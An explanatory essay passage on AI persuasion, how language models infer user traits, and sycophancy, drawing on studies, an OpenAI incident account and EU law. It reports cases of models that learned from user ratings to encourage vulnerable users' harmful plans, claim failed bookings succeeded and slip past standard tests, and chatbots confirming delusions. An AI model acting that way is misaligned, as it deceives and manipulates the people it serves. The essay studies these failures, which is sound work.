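Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners also rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers could no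 longer detect a difference in persuasion between the unrestricted AI and people.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, to fewer than five in all. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose claims that suited the listener, or simply because they explained them better. In an analysis that included the restricted AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this too could be chance (p = 0.07). The AI could make up for any skill people have in judging a listener by making more claims.

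Human persuaders also reported that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, open questions or the listener's values than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

As in the earlier study, false claims did not hinder persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (r = 0.05).

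The fourth study measured behaviour, with eighteen canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each trying to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information changed attitudes more readily than they moved people to political action. Here the AI did change behaviour, and the information it used was about what a donation would achieve. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from choosing a medical treatment.

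### What strangers in a text chat can't show

Everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger, usually for less than fifteen minutes, so the personal information available was limited to questionnaire answers or whatever the person typed in a few turns. A friend of twenty years knows which arguments someone has already rejected, whose opinion she respects and when she is too tired to argue. No persuader in these studies had that kind of knowledge, so the 0.43 points are weak evidence of how much it would add.

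People also listen differently to someone they have known for a long time. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between friends, or from a doctor to a patient, can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the listener already trusts. A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year might earn similar trust. None of these experiments tested that trust combined with the large number of claims an AI can make.

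The effect of a single conversation mostly fades. The researchers in the 2026 study contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Someone who talks to the same adviser every week may not have time to return to her old opinion, or she may tire of the subject and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues let people take part more than once, but on a different issue each time within a study, and they list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

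The choice of subject may also make profiles look less useful than they are. Many people share the same few reasons for opposing a tax or a new road, or for hesitating over a vaccine, so an AI that knows the common arguments already has most of what it needs. Private decisions depend more on the person's circumstances. Suppose a swindler wants the woman with atrial fibrillation to move her savings. Knowing that her husband died in March and used to handle the money would help him a great deal, because he could offer to take over the task she dreads. Someone who knew nothing about her and made 37 claims about interest rates might get nowhere. An experiment that asks people to rate government policies can't measure the value of knowing about the husband, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to defraud her.

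## What language models infer about users, and what training does with it

A swindler has to know that a woman is widowed before he can exploit her grief. People volunteer facts like that to chatbots, and a chatbot can infer others from how they write. Kumar and Garrabrant expected that it would be hard to keep models of humans out of AI systems. Language models are a good test of this prediction, because nobody programs them to keep a profile of the user, and researchers can look inside some of them to see whether they have one anyway.

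### Reading traits from a model's activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta chatbot model that anyone can download. Each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as 5,120 numbers called activations. A *probe* is a formula that estimates a user trait from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total t into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−t).

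Suppose a model's activations were only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and a probe for "older adult" had the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. The weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which gives a probability of 75%. A researcher can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the weights to its activations. Adding twice the weights changes the three numbers to 3.6, −0.4 and −0.3, and the probability rises to 95%. The model then writes its answer from the altered numbers.

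To find the weights, the researchers needed conversations with people whose traits they knew. They couldn't find any, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status in 13,900 conversations. They trained the probes on four fifths of these and tested them on the rest. The best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

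The researchers then steered the model while it answered 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings on every question for age and education, on 97% for socioeconomic status and on 93% for gender.

Some of the changes affected content as well as style. When the researchers asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said that there were no direct flights.

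### What the readings establish

A trait can be readable in the activations without affecting the answers, because activations can carry information from the conversation that the model doesn't use. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the probes against a program that only counts words and short strings of letters in the conversations. The program was right 91% to 98% of the time. It beat the best probe for education, and for the other three traits the best probe made only 10% to about 25% fewer errors than the program.

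The probes' accuracy therefore shows that the role-played users revealed the trait in what they wrote. It doesn't establish whether the model forms a picture of its user. To find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

The steering results are better evidence, because changing the activations changed the answers. But the researchers chose the size of the change and picked questions whose answers were likely to depend on the trait, so the results don't show how far an ordinary conversation moves the model in the same direction.

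Chen and colleagues also had 19 people use the chatbot with the probes' readings displayed beside it. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A display that always showed "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right about 86% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and probably all were under 65.

The display wrongly classed one man as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him, although he hadn't mentioned his gender. He later asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A woman reported better answers after she set her gender to male. These are anecdotes from a small study of one model, but they suggest that the display's readings were related to the chatbot's advice.

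Later work has found similar signs in newer models. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) applied probing and steering to 13 attributes in three small open models, including Qwen3-8B. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that discussing topics stereotypically associated with a group shifted models' internal representation of the user, for some groups even when the user had said at the start that they belonged to a different one. So the facts a person states about herself (degree 2) may not override what the model infers (degree 3).

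A designer will therefore struggle to turn a general language model into an adviser that doesn't model the individual. She can switch off the language model's memory of earlier conversations, but the messages themselves contain clues about the user. Even if researchers could remove the model's representation of its users, anyone with the messages could infer some of the same traits by counting words.

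### Training on approval

What a model does with such clues depends partly on its training. Companies usually train a chatbot by having it write answers, rating them, and adjusting the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the ratings come from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers retrained the model on the ratings after each round.

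| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes to hear support for it | Encourage the user |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the bad consequences |
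| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an unwelcome truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a few such users. Each user had a short background implying either that the person was gullible and over-dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions.

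An invented example shows why a few users can be enough. Suppose 98 of every 100 users are independent and rate caution 8 out of 10 and encouragement 1. The other two are gullible and rate caution 2 and encouragement 10.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Advises caution to everyone | 7.88 |
| Encourages everyone | 1.18 |
| Encourages only the gullible users | 8.04 |

Training on these ratings favours the third approach, which requires the model to distinguish the two kinds of user. In the experiment, the model learned to do this even when only 2% of users were gullible. It encouraged the gullible users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares, and it did not depend on backgrounds that described the users as gullible.

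The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the training often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but instead asked users whether they were sure they wanted to go, a problem that is harder to detect.

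Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. After training with 2% gullible users, the model scored the same as before on tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or frank advice. Adding safety training improved the scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour. A test set of general questions contains few messages from the people the model treats differently.

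Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed to this than users. A model usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average (degree 1). A user rates replies to her own messages, so training can teach the model to associate a way of writing with a weakness.

The study used small models that are now old, though the researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. More importantly, the users were simulated, and the researchers decided that some of them would reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many real users reward harmful answers.

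### The GPT-4o update

A less selective version of the problem reached real users in 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

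The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

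The checks before the release resembled those that failed in the simulations. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

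This is OpenAI's own account, written within days, and it can't establish how much each change contributed. Nobody outside the company can rerun the training with the ratings left out to check. OpenAI found the problem within three days because the model was flattering so many people. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, OpenAI might have missed it with the same monitoring.

### Memory and agreement

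*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of memory directly. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini as they normally would, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

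The models answered without context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short profile that a program extracted from the history, along with an instruction to personalise the answer. The last two columns show the percentage-point change from the first.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
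| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

These extra agreements are hard to defend as better advice. An adviser who knows someone well might have good reason to take her side, but a student's questions about statistics homework or travel give little evidence of whether she was wrong in an invented quarrel. The results for GPT 5.1 show that the extra agreements can be avoided.

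It is less clear that the models agreed more because they had learned about the student. How accurately a model described a student's personality did not predict how much more it agreed with her. Adding unrelated conversations of the same length, with no information about the student, also increased agreement in three of the models, by 5 to 15 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise mattered more than the content of the profile. They could have tested this by giving the models another student's profile with the same instruction.

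*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) made a similar comparison with 14 models and invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the person asking raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points when it came just before the question. A profile of someone else had little effect, which suggests that the content matters. The asker's profile had a weaker effect when about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) separated it from the question. Many assistants put the profile or earlier conversations in front of each new question, which may be the worst place for them.

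Mirroring someone's politics seems to need more information about her than agreeing with her does. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views. Access to the conversations alone made no clear difference to the ratings. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point closer to her views than when it could not infer her politics at all. GPT 4.1 Mini gave a somewhat accurate description for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%, although few of the conversations were about politics.

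The students aren't typical of all users, and two weeks is short compared with a year of daily use. The researchers had no access to the memory features of commercial chatbots, so they built a simple version. GPT-4o judged the dilemmas and agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample of answers. A company that can switch memory on for a random half of its users could measure the effect much better.

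### What happens in real conversations

The largest study of real use comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and its collaborators. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace her judgement of right and wrong, or lead her to act against her values.

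The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might severely distort someone's beliefs about reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential for one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

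Claude seldom invented facts in these conversations. More often it confirmed what the user already suspected, for example that colleagues or the police were secretly following him. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A user would describe her partner, and Claude would declare him a narcissist based only on her account. An adviser can therefore mislead someone by claiming too much insight into a person it has never met, even if it knows little about the person it is advising.

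The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have taken an action that went against their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. These figures probably miss many cases, because most people wouldn't return to the chat to report what happened.

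But some of these users might have believed or done the same things without Claude. Someone who thinks his neighbours are spying on him could find confirmation on a forum. The study had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show how much harm Claude caused. Among conversations that users rated, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed.

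Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, users tended to rate the conversations poorly once they appeared to have acted on them. This was true of users who had acted against their own values, but those who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversations above average. They presumably did not know the belief was false, so a company that trained on their ratings could not use those ratings to detect the problem.

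Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a more typical training signal would reward such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a program trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of harmful ones. The program therefore did little to discourage bad behaviour, though it was better than the simulated users of 2024, whose ratings strongly rewarded it.

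To study the worst cases, researchers have to follow individuals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers also found sycophancy in the smaller number with GPT-5, but they had too little data to compare the two models. Logs collected for a study of delusion can show how such conversations unfold, but not how often they happen or whether the chatbot started them.

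Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, in 25% of those about relationships, and in 38% of those about spirituality. The 25% is much higher than the 8% in the earlier study partly because this study covered only people seeking guidance and its grader counted milder failings. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others.

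Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write invented relationship problems for training its next models. It then had the new models continue the opening parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and another Claude model graded the results. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models.

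In one of Anthropic's examples, a model uses information about a person to be franker with them. Someone asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

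## Designs and rules that limit what an adviser knows or aims at

Claude Opus 4.7 used a person's anxious messages to give a franker answer because of how Anthropic had trained it. The person could not inspect that training, and a later version might go back to flattering them. Some designs try to depend less on good training by limiting what an adviser knows about the person or what it tries to achieve.

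### A predictor with no stake in the answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. It estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given some information, and has no goals of its own. LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, argues that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another.

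*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that includes rewriting the training data so that a claim becomes a record of somebody making it. "Warfarin is rat poison" becomes "a forum user wrote that warfarin is rat poison". Only measurements, proofs and the like count as facts. The system has to work out whether a claim is true by treating its truth as one possible reason why somebody wrote it. This should stop the system from copying the way people write, including their habits of flattering and persuading.

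Another part, the Predictor, turns a question into a probability. It can answer directly or with help from an Explainer, which suggests statements that bear on the question. Suppose someone asks how likely the woman with atrial fibrillation is to have a stroke this year if her doctor prescribes apixaban. The Explainer might suggest "she will keep taking the tablets". If the Predictor thinks this 70% likely, with a stroke risk of 1 in 100 if she does and 4 in 100 if she stops, her overall risk is

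0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 in 100.

The direct answer should also be 1.9, and the training penalises the Predictor when such answers disagree. Ordinary language models aren't trained this way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which their probabilities broke even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to one.

The last part, the Scaffold, is ordinary program code that controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. If a patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming herself without the answer and a 3 in 1,000 chance with it, the answer triples the risk. If the designers allow no more than a doubling, the Scaffold withholds the answer. This check could have protected the imaginary patient who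 killed herself after a machine told her that she would soon die.

Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor based on what happens after people use them. Retraining on thumbs-up ratings would break this rule, and Karnofsky's plan to keep adjusting a tool until its output looked desirable probably would too.

Scientist AI needs knowledge of people. It had to estimate whether the woman would keep taking her tablets, and it has to forecast how people will react to its own answers. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep such knowledge out of powerful systems, whereas Bengio and colleagues allow it and try to remove any reason the system might have to use it. But a user may still have a reason. Anyone with access could ask the Predictor how likely the woman is to take her tablets after each of three letters, then send the letter with the highest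 estimate. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that people could use the system to write tailored propaganda, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next. They suggested that it refuse dangerous requests, and that laws back this up. The 2026 safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse.

That argument is mathematical, and nobody has yet tested a complete system. Its conclusion is that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if such Predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't favour them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity with a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks. To harm 100 users by wrongly approving 100 replies to each, the Predictor must make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1 in 100 Predictors made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 would make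 them all.

They stress that the figure is only illustrative, and it depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A Predictor that had seen too few messages from people in a manic state might misjudge thousands of such messages for the same reason. The argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. No one can directly calculate how rare dangerous Predictors are, and the part that rewrites the training data exists only as a list of requirements.

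### Who explains the number?

The woman in the earlier example halves every figure that doctors give her. If the Predictor reports her risk without tablets as 4%, she may believe it is 2%. If she asks for the reasons, the system can return the Explainer's statements along with the number, and the 2025 proposal would let her question any step further. But the Explainer chooses statements because they improve the prediction, not because she will understand them, and no part of the design is meant to detect that she halves the figure.

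Somebody still has to turn the number 0.04 into a sentence. Bengio and colleagues require any choice the Scaffold makes to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. A programmer could meet this requirement by using one fixed sentence for everybody, which is degree 0 or 1 on the scale of modelling. If the programmer instead passed the number to a chatbot trained on users' approval, the chatbot could still choose its words to please the user, even though the number itself was not chosen that way.

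### One tested format for everyone

Some fixed sentences are much better than others. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, a test detects 90% of cases, and 9% of healthy people also test positive. Many people conclude that someone who tests positive almost certainly has the disease. *Natural frequencies* present the same facts as counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy people. So about 9% of those who test positive (9 of 98) have the disease. The forensic expert did something similar when she said that about ten other men in the town would also match.

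*Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 20 years of experiments with problems like this. On average, about 4% of people solved them when they saw probabilities and about 24% when they saw natural frequencies. This is a big improvement for a change that requires no information about the reader, but about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong.

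Fact boxes do the arithmetic for the reader by listing how many people have each good or bad outcome with and without a medicine. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, sent American adults real advertisements for two heartburn medicines. One group's advertisements had the usual small print, and the other group's had a fact box in its place.

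| | Small print | Fact box |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one medicine was much more effective | 8% | 70% |
| Knew that the side effects were similar | 38% | 80% |
| Would choose the more effective medicine | 31% | 68% |

In a companion trial about medicines that prevent heart disease, 72% of the fact-box group knew how much a statin lowers the risk, compared with 9% of the others. Most of the others overestimated the benefit, and 65% did so by a factor of at least ten.

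The small print in an advertisement is easy to improve on, and only about half of the people sent the survey returned it. Their choice was also imaginary and had an obvious right answer, since one medicine worked better and did no more harm. The woman choosing between warfarin and apixaban needs to weigh blood tests against a second daily tablet, and a box can only list them.

A standard format can include personal numbers. A bowel screening program, for example, can print each person's own risk in the box, which requires their test results but no information about their beliefs. The designers still have to learn which mistakes readers commonly make, for example by interviewing people, as the radon brochure writers did. They will miss unusual misreadings, such as the woman's habit of halving figures.

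### Asking instead of guessing

An adviser can deal with unusual readers by asking them questions. In Google's study of people with real symptoms, a standard list of questions worked about as well as questions the chatbot chose. But doctors already know which facts to ask about for a diagnosis, while a person's wishes may be harder to list in advance.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model can learn such wishes. Some people wrote down what they wanted, some labelled examples, and others answered questions from GPT-4. The tasks included recommending articles and judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases, often more accurately after asking questions than after reading instructions people had written themselves. People found answering questions less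 work, and said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. Such questions partly solve the problem of the patient who doesn't know what is relevant. But the experiment did not test whether people went on to choose better.

An adviser needs some model of people in general to know what to ask. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are better suited to apixaban and 40 to warfarin, and a program can ask each patient one question.

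| Question | Would suit apixaban and say yes | Would suit warfarin and say yes | Right recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recommend apixaban to all) | | | 60 |
| "Do regular blood tests bother you?" | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 80 |
| "Do you often forget your evening tablet?" | 20 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 70 |

The designers can work out from earlier patients that the question about blood tests is more useful, and put it first for everyone. All the facts about the current patient come from her, so this is degree 2.

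Asking questions has its own risks, however. In the game with three proposals, a persuader used questions to find out which facts to withhold. Questions can also lead people. A program meant to get the woman to take apixaban could ask "How would you feel if you had a stroke?" and never mention bleeding. A clinic could reduce this danger by publishing a fixed list of questions that covers each option fairly, but then a doctor would have to follow up any unexpected answers.

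### A profile the person can read and correct

An adviser that someone uses for years needs to remember her answers, because repeating them at every visit would be tiresome. It will probably also draw conclusions from them, which is degree 3. One safeguard is to show her what it has recorded and concluded, and let her correct it.

The philosopher Benjamin Lang has proposed personal AI advisers that would help people reason about what they value and who they want to become. Matthieu Queloz, another philosopher, objected that adviser and user would not reason as equals, because the user can't match the adviser's memory. If she says what she really values, the adviser can reply, perhaps wrongly, that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier.

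Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepted that she would find this hard to resist, but thought that strong evidence should be hard to resist wherever it comes from. He compared her situation with hearing the same thing from 30 close friends and relatives, or finding the pattern in her own diary.

This is persuasive when someone's moods are short-lived. A man who decides to resign after every quarrel with his manager, and is glad by Monday that he didn't, would benefit from an adviser that remembers the other quarrels. But suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation has said 132 times that she hates going to the clinic for blood tests. Then her husband dies, and she says she would like a reason to go out. Her earlier statements were good evidence of what she wanted while he was alive, but they are poor evidence now,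 and her friends would know why she had changed her mind.

The number 132 may also exaggerate the evidence. If she was answering the same leading question each time, the adviser learns little more from all the answers than from one, much as the radiologists' own reading and the AI's estimate overlapped because both came from the same X-ray. A diary has less of this problem because nobody else chooses what she writes about. The adviser could show her the dated entries and the questions that prompted them, instead of only the total, and ask what has changed since March. It should usually trust the record on facts such as her prescriptions, but defer to her on what she wants.

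Lang's adviser would need some theory of how people's values change to tell a lapse from a real change of heart, and he suggests that its makers may have to tell users which theory it uses. Otherwise, he would have the adviser take in information only from the person it advises, to protect users from outsiders. But he admits that it would be hard to verify that a company had built it this way, and that a seemingly personal adviser might secretly serve someone else's values.

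Language models also infer traits from the way people write, and these inferences may not appear in the profile that a user can see and edit. If she corrects "retired" to "works part-time", the model may still treat her as retired. The study that let people see and change a model's internal readings was too small to show whether such controls protect anyone from being steered.

### Scoring the adviser on what people understand

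A designer might let the adviser use what it knows but change what it is rewarded for. Researchers could test patients on the facts afterwards and score the adviser on their answers, instead of counting how many take a tablet or give a thumbs-up. This permits degree 4, because the adviser may choose its words for their effect on one person.

Testing users with questions and answers written by somebody else would remove the incentive that led a chatbot to encourage gullible simulated users. A user who has heard only encouragement will get the questions about the dangers wrong.

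It is also very close to what Yudkowsky warned about, a program that searches for the words that will give the user accurate beliefs. If the test asks only one question, it fails in the way he expected, because the false letter that puts the woman's risk at 8 in 100 leaves her with the right answer, 4. A second question, about the figure in the clinic's records, helps because each letter in the table claims to report that figure.

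| Letter | Her own risk, as she sees it | The clinic's figure, as she sees it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your risk is 4 in 100" | 2 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 1 |
| "Your risk is 8 in 100" | 4 in 100 | 8 in 100 | 1 |
| "Your risk is 4 in 100, and this already allows for exaggeration" | 4 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 2 |

The true and helpful letter now wins if what it says about exaggeration is correct. A broader test is harder to satisfy with lies because a lie that corrects one belief tends to leave another wrong. Yudkowsky's patient died because she believed the forecast that she would, and her case needs a different rule. The test should cover only facts that the adviser can't change, such as past trial results, and not predictions about the patient.

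These changes answer his examples but not his whole objection, because the test protects only what it measures. If frightened patients remember facts better, an adviser scored on memory may learn to frighten them, although nobody intended that. It might also drill patients in the answers, which researchers could reduce by testing them a week later on questions the adviser hasn't seen. Researchers should not also reward the adviser when patients get the treatment they prefer, as in the arthritis trial's measure of a good decision, because the adviser could earn that reward by changing what the patients prefer.

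The danger is smaller if the selection happens only once. Researchers can try several versions of a fact box on a few hundred people, keep the one that readers understand best, and print it for everybody. They have still chosen words by their effect, but any doctor or journalist can check the single text. An adviser that picks new words for each of a million people produces a million texts that nobody else reads. The evidence comes from the safer method. The fact-box trials measured what people understood, as the radon studies did, but they compared finished texts rather than training an adviser on the scores.

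Testing also takes patients' time, and those who agree to it may differ from those who refuse. Whoever writes the questions decides which facts matter and may overlook travel, as the leaflet's writers did.

### What European law forbids

Companies might not adopt any of these designs voluntarily if steering people is profitable. The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of steering. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique seriously weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

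Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation and distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or probably will cause, significant harm. Under this ban, authorities don't have to show that the system weakened the person's ability to make an informed decision. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

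The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these bans as allowing personal tailoring in itself. An advertiser may use AI to fit its messages to people's preferences, and a bank may consider a client's age when it offers a loan, provided they follow other laws. The Commission treats influence as lawful persuasion when its aims are open, the information is accurate and relevant, and people can still judge for themselves. Manipulation is usually hidden, exploits psychological weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense.

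In one of its examples, a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support is using persuasion. A system that secretly detects when customers are most likely to buy, and offers them higher prices at that moment, is manipulating them, although both systems model the person in much the same way. Consent can also make a difference, as a language-learning program may use subliminal techniques if users understand and freely agree.

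A company can break the law without meaning to. The Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because those techniques earn good ratings from people, as happened in the experiments with simulated users. Precautions count in the developer's favour. Occasional false statements by a chatbot may not count as deception if the company has warned users and added safeguards, but the Commission is less lenient about false statements on health, education and elections. The political chatbots that made many false claims might therefore be at more legal risk than a chatbot that gets the plot of a film wrong.

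If a swindler uses AI to get an older widow's savings by exploiting her reduced mental abilities, the ban in Article 5(1)(b) applies. If he exploits only her loneliness, that ban doesn't apply, because anyone can be lonely, but the ban in Article 5(1)(a) still may. The authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. For highly personalised manipulation, which an average person might never see, they can consider its effect on the individual instead.

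Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delays the Act's duties for high-risk systems and, from 2 December 2026, adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Neither change concerns manipulation. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

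Even on the Commission's reading, the bans allow much ordinary steering. Suppose a clinic used AI to write the frightening letter about strokes that pushed 22 patients from warfarin to apixaban. The letter may well have weakened their ability to decide. But doctors prescribe both medicines for good reasons, so the authorities would struggle to show that taking the less suitable one was a significant harm.
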